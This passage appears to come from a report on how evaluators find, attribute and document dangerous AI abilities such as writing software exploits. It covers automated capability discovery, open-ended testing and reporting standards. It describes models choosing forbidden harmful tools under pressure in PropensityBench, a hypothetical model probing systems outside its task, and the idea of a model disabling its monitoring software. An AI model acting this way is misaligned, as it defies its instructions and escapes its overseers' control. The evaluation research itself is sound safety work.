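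The remedy also depends on where the ability came from. If it depends on a small, recognisable body of text, the developer can filter that text out before training the next model, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biological threats. If training accidentally rewarded the ability, the developer can fix the tasks that rewarded it. If the ability came with general programming skill, there may be no specific text or task to remove, and undoing the improvements that produced it would also make the model worse at repairing flaws in code.

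Filtering the training text comes too late for a model that already exists. Restricting access works immediately, whatever the ability's origin. Safety training can also help, and OpenAI says it began such training specifically for cybersecurity with GPT-5.2. But safety training mainly changes which requests a model accepts, and OpenAI was able to loosen those limits when it made GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Responsibility for an ability also depends on whose training produced it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, want a clearer connection between the safety work of companies that build general models and that of companies that use them, partly so that the right party takes responsibility. One of their examples is a language model fine-tuned to plan voyages for autonomous ships. Suppose such a model turns out to be good at planning routes that avoid coastguard patrols.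 If the original model could already do this, its developer is best placed to warn other customers. If the shipping company's fine-tuning produced the ability, that company should answer for it and change its training data. In either case, both companies would still have to keep smugglers from using the model.

An unexpected ability can also show that the list of tests is incomplete. Many of the methods safety engineers use to list hazards start from what a system is meant to do. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers consider how departures from the intended function could cause harm. McDermid and colleagues explain that the growth of autonomous systems has led engineers to also examine whether a system is safe when it works as intended. A general-purpose model has no complete description of its intended function, and skill at writing exploits is neither a failure nor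 something the developer meant to provide, so both methods could miss it.

If testers find a strong ability that appears in neither the training plan nor the threat scenarios, the method used to list abilities for testing has missed at least one and may have missed others. This follows only if the ability was unexpected; being unintended is not enough. For example, Claude Opus 5's ability to write exploits was unintended by Anthropic's account but not a surprise, so finding it gave little evidence about what else the list had missed.

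### Searching for abilities that nobody listed

One way to search is to have an AI model invent the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that invents tests the "scientist" and the model that takes them the "subject". One model can play both parts. The program starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then repeats four steps:

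1. It shows the scientist a random sample of tasks from the archive.
2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes code to run and score them. It also checks its own work and adjusts the difficulty to the subject.
3. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal if it is not "interestingly new" by comparison.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records a discovered ability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

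Code scores tasks that have one correct answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest. With GPT-4o also acting as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents per task. They included logic puzzles, programming, legal interpretation and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a new version of a well-known logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

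Lu and colleagues recruited people online to check the results. These reviewers judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgements of the answers mostly matched the automatic scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the automatic scores were slightly too high and matched least well on the hardest tasks. This is a drawback when testing for dangerous abilities, because the hardest tasks are often the ones that matter.

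One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight also looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. On the most natural reading, the object is 7 units tall in the front view (a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top) but 5 units tall in the side view. GPT-4o described a pyramid with a total height of 5, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

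The choice of scientist affects what the search finds. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, the program found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract or unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists. The search with GPT-4o as the scientist was far from finished after 5,000 rounds, when about 20 per cent of its proposals were still new, compared with an average of 27 per cent over the whole run.

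Evaluators could estimate how many abilities they have missed by using the method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose two teams search independently. One finds 30 dangerous abilities, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all dangerous abilities, the total is 20/0.4 = 50. The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because each team is likely to miss abilities that the other doesn't think of, as would two AI scientists with similar training data.

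The experiments covered only text tasks that the subject could complete in a single reply, so the search would have missed an ability like attacking a company network, which takes dozens of steps. Lu and colleagues recommend the search as an addition to existing safety tests, not a replacement. The program could also record a refused task as a failure even when the subject has the ability, so an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should first remove the refusals.

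Two papers take related approaches. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves models and tasks together. It uses prompts much like those of Lu and colleagues to request a family of tasks that is "interestingly different" from earlier ones and the specific capability that each family measures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests agents, which combine a language model with software that manages its work over many steps. When an agent fails, the program proposes an explanation and creates "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected cause but change the subject, data or output format. If the agent fails on these too, that supports the explanation.

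Evaluators could investigate a surprising success with sibling tasks, which *ProbeAgent* uses to look for failures. If a model unexpectedly breaks one kind of encryption, they could give it other tasks that keep the mathematical weakness it seemed to use and change everything else. If it still succeeds, it probably has a general ability to exploit that weakness. Harding and Sharadin propose a similar test for whether a model is trying to do a task.

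### What experts can find, and what they miss

Experts can also explore a model without a fixed set of questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving models long, messy real-world tasks and studying a few attempts closely. They argue that ordinary benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a model can do in use, because such benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify and score. In the test they report, an agent completed its task with only one manual intervention, which was avoidable. They take this as a sign that such tests can give early warning of abilities that may soon become widespread.

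A few attempts cannot show how reliable an ability is, so an open-ended test is better for discovering that an ability may exist than for comparing it with a threshold. Once experts have found a possible ability, evaluators can build a larger test to measure it.

Anthropic's search for unknown software flaws shows how open-ended such testing can be. Its researchers put a program in an isolated environment and essentially asked Mythos Preview, in one paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model decided which code to read and what to try. The researchers first had the model rate how likely each file was to contain interesting flaws, then assigned each copy of the model a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

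Even so, the researchers mostly looked for one kind of flaw, errors in how programs use memory. Carlini and colleagues explain that these errors are easy to verify automatically and that their team has long experience of exploiting them. These are good reasons, but the search was therefore most thorough where the researchers were already experts. They could have missed an equally strong ability in an area that none of them knew well.

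NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, warns that automating scoring can lead evaluators to favour abilities that machines can easily score. It recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. To find unlisted abilities, evaluators will probably need both broad automated searches and experts from several fields to examine the strangest results.

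### One record for two models

Suppose Models A and B, from different companies, get the same score on a test of finding software flaws, but only Model A was trained to find them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work, for example, whereas Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws. The record below shows how an evaluator could describe both models. It is not an existing standard, and its numbers are invented. It combines published distinctions between capability, propensity and affordance, and between a model and the conditions of its test.

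| Heading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measured | Finding one hidden flaw in each of 200 new programs, with the source code; no exploits | Same |
| Elicitation | Five attempts per program, debugging tools, extra training to stop refusals | Same |
| Reliability | Finds 60% of flaws within five attempts (95% interval 53–67%) and 41% on the first | Same |
| Who could use it | Programmers without security training, for $20 per program | Same |
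| Unprompted behaviour | Probed systems outside its task in 2 of 500 ordinary coding jobs | Same |
| Evidence about origin | Training plan lists 40,000 flaw-finding tasks; a smaller model trained without them finds few flaws | Developer denies training for it; an auditor found no such tasks; a smaller model trained without security reports still finds many flaws |

The cost of finding a flaw has to include failed attempts. Five attempts on each of 200 programs at $4 an attempt cost $4,000, or about $33 for each of the 120 flaws found. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took 1,000 runs and cost nearly $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

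The entry on users needs its own evidence. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This shows that some non-experts can use the model this way, but engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. An evaluator would need to run a trial with other people to learn how widely the result applies.

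The entry on unprompted behaviour has to specify the conditions, because a model's propensity can vary greatly with them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the instructions warned the model not to use the harmful one. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose harmful tools in 79.0 per cent of cases by the benchmark's overall score. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the score rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent when the harmful tools had harmless-sounding names, although their descriptions and the warnings stayed the same.

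Sehwag and colleagues also found that this tendency was only weakly related to a model's general capability. Evaluators therefore can't infer from a model's score at finding flaws whether it will go looking for them. They also can't assume that Model A is more inclined to probe other people's systems just because its developer trained it to find flaws. They have to test that inclination separately, preferably with and without pressure.

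The first five entries are the same for both models, so both need equally strong protection for their weights and the same limits on access. If a safety framework sets its threshold at 50 per cent on this test, both models have crossed it. The evaluator should also tell the makers of widely used software to expect more reports of flaws from either model.

Other decisions differ between the two models. Model A's developer could leave the 40,000 tasks out of the next model's training and expect much less of the ability, while Model B's developer should plan for the ability to return and probably grow. Other companies with strong programming models should take Model B as a warning and run the same test. The evaluators should also extend their tests differently for each model. For Model A, they could try programming languages and kinds of flaw that the tasks didn't cover, to see how far the training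 carries over. For Model B, they could look for other things a very good programmer might be able to do, such as disabling the software that monitors the model.

Suppose the auditor later discovers that Model B's developer bought a set of programming exercises that included 5,000 flaw-finding tasks. The evaluator would revise the last entry and might recommend removing those tasks next time. The other entries and the safeguards would stay the same.

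### When the origin is unknown or disputed

Evaluators will seldom know enough about an ability's origin to complete this record, but they can write "unknown" and list the evidence they have. Decisions about safeguards do not need to wait for a better answer. For forecasting, it is safer to assume that an ability of unknown origin will also appear in the next model, because testing for an ability that turns out to be absent does much less harm than missing one that is present.

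A developer might also try to escape blame by calling an ability unintended. The record removes part of this incentive, because the claim does not reduce the safeguards. Where blame depends on the claim, a statement the developer wrote before training is better evidence than one it wrote after an embarrassing test. An auditor could ask for a dated list of the abilities the developer aims for and those it only expects, with a probability for each.

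The developer could keep this list private until someone needs to check it. Carlini and colleagues publish a cryptographic hash of each document about a flaw that they cannot yet describe in public. The hash is a short string of characters calculated from the document, but it does not reveal the contents. When they release the document, outsiders can calculate the hash again and confirm that nobody has changed the text. A developer could do the same with its training plans. This would prove that the plan existed before the test but not that it was honest or complete, so the auditor would still have to compare it with the actual training tasks.

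### How the description can change the answer

The same ability can count as intended when described as "coding" and unintended when described as "writing exploits". Developers and critics could therefore each choose the description that suited them.

Almost any ability can be called unintended if it is described narrowly enough, or intended if it is described broadly enough. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that appears when one frame of a video contains 65,536 separate slices. No developer plans for a model to find that particular flaw, even if it trains the model on thousands of others. But the same ability counts as intended if evaluators describe it as "solving problems with computers".

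Evaluators can usually use the threat scenario to decide how finely to describe an ability. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it because an attacker needs both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, divide exploit development into two steps: turning a flaw into a useful building block for an attack, and combining such blocks into a complete attack. Their biggest worry about Mythos Preview was that it could do both steps. These distinctions matter because a model that can do only the first step leaves the attacker with difficult work to do. Whether a flaw involves 65,536 slices or 70,000 doesn't change how much work the attacker has left.

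Evaluators should therefore decide how to describe an ability before they ask whether the developer intended it, and keep that description fixed afterwards. They can also report what the developer intended at more than one level of generality. For Mythos Preview, a record could say that Anthropic aimed for skill at coding, and that it says it did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit flaws. Knowing that the developer sought a closely related skill helps readers judge whether it should have expected the dangerous one.

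A score has to be traceable to the specific ability tested. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces each reported score through five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a collection that combines several, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a scoring rule. For example, a reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" may be a model's accuracy on only the advanced questions in one 500-question version. Similarly, a high "cybersecurity" score could come almost entirely from finding flaws, and an evaluator who recorded only the total could credit the model with an untested ability to exploit them.

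### What reporting standards ask for

Published standards already cover much of the record. The closest is STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests related to chemical and biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and they say it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas. Evaluators who follow it report the threat scenario, an example question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results, and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

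STREAM does not ask how the model acquired the ability or what the model tends to do unprompted. But it does ask for predictions about performance in the near future, which a developer can hardly justify without some view of where the ability came from. It also asks whether reports mention notable disagreements about what the results mean, and a dispute about the ability's origin would fit there. If publishing a detail would help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body and publishing a statement from that body. Developers could treat confidential training data the same way.

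Other standards have different purposes. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes short summaries to address weaknesses in the reproducibility, accessibility and accountability of current reports. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, introduced a draft for public comment in January 2026 and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The July guide by NAAIMES, which builds on that draft, tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what they have left out and measure the components of an ability separately. This would help with the problem of description. The guide does not cover tests of propensity, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who followed it alone could complete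 about half of the record.

Evaluators often leave out more basic information than where an ability came from. Reuel and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers supplied 16.6 per cent of these details and the developers none. 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5 per cent about half the time.

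These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, and reports on dangerous abilities may be more careful. But if two organisations can get clearly different scores for the same model on the same test, evaluators should report elicitation and reliability properly before comparing the origins of models' abilities. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether two models have the same ability.
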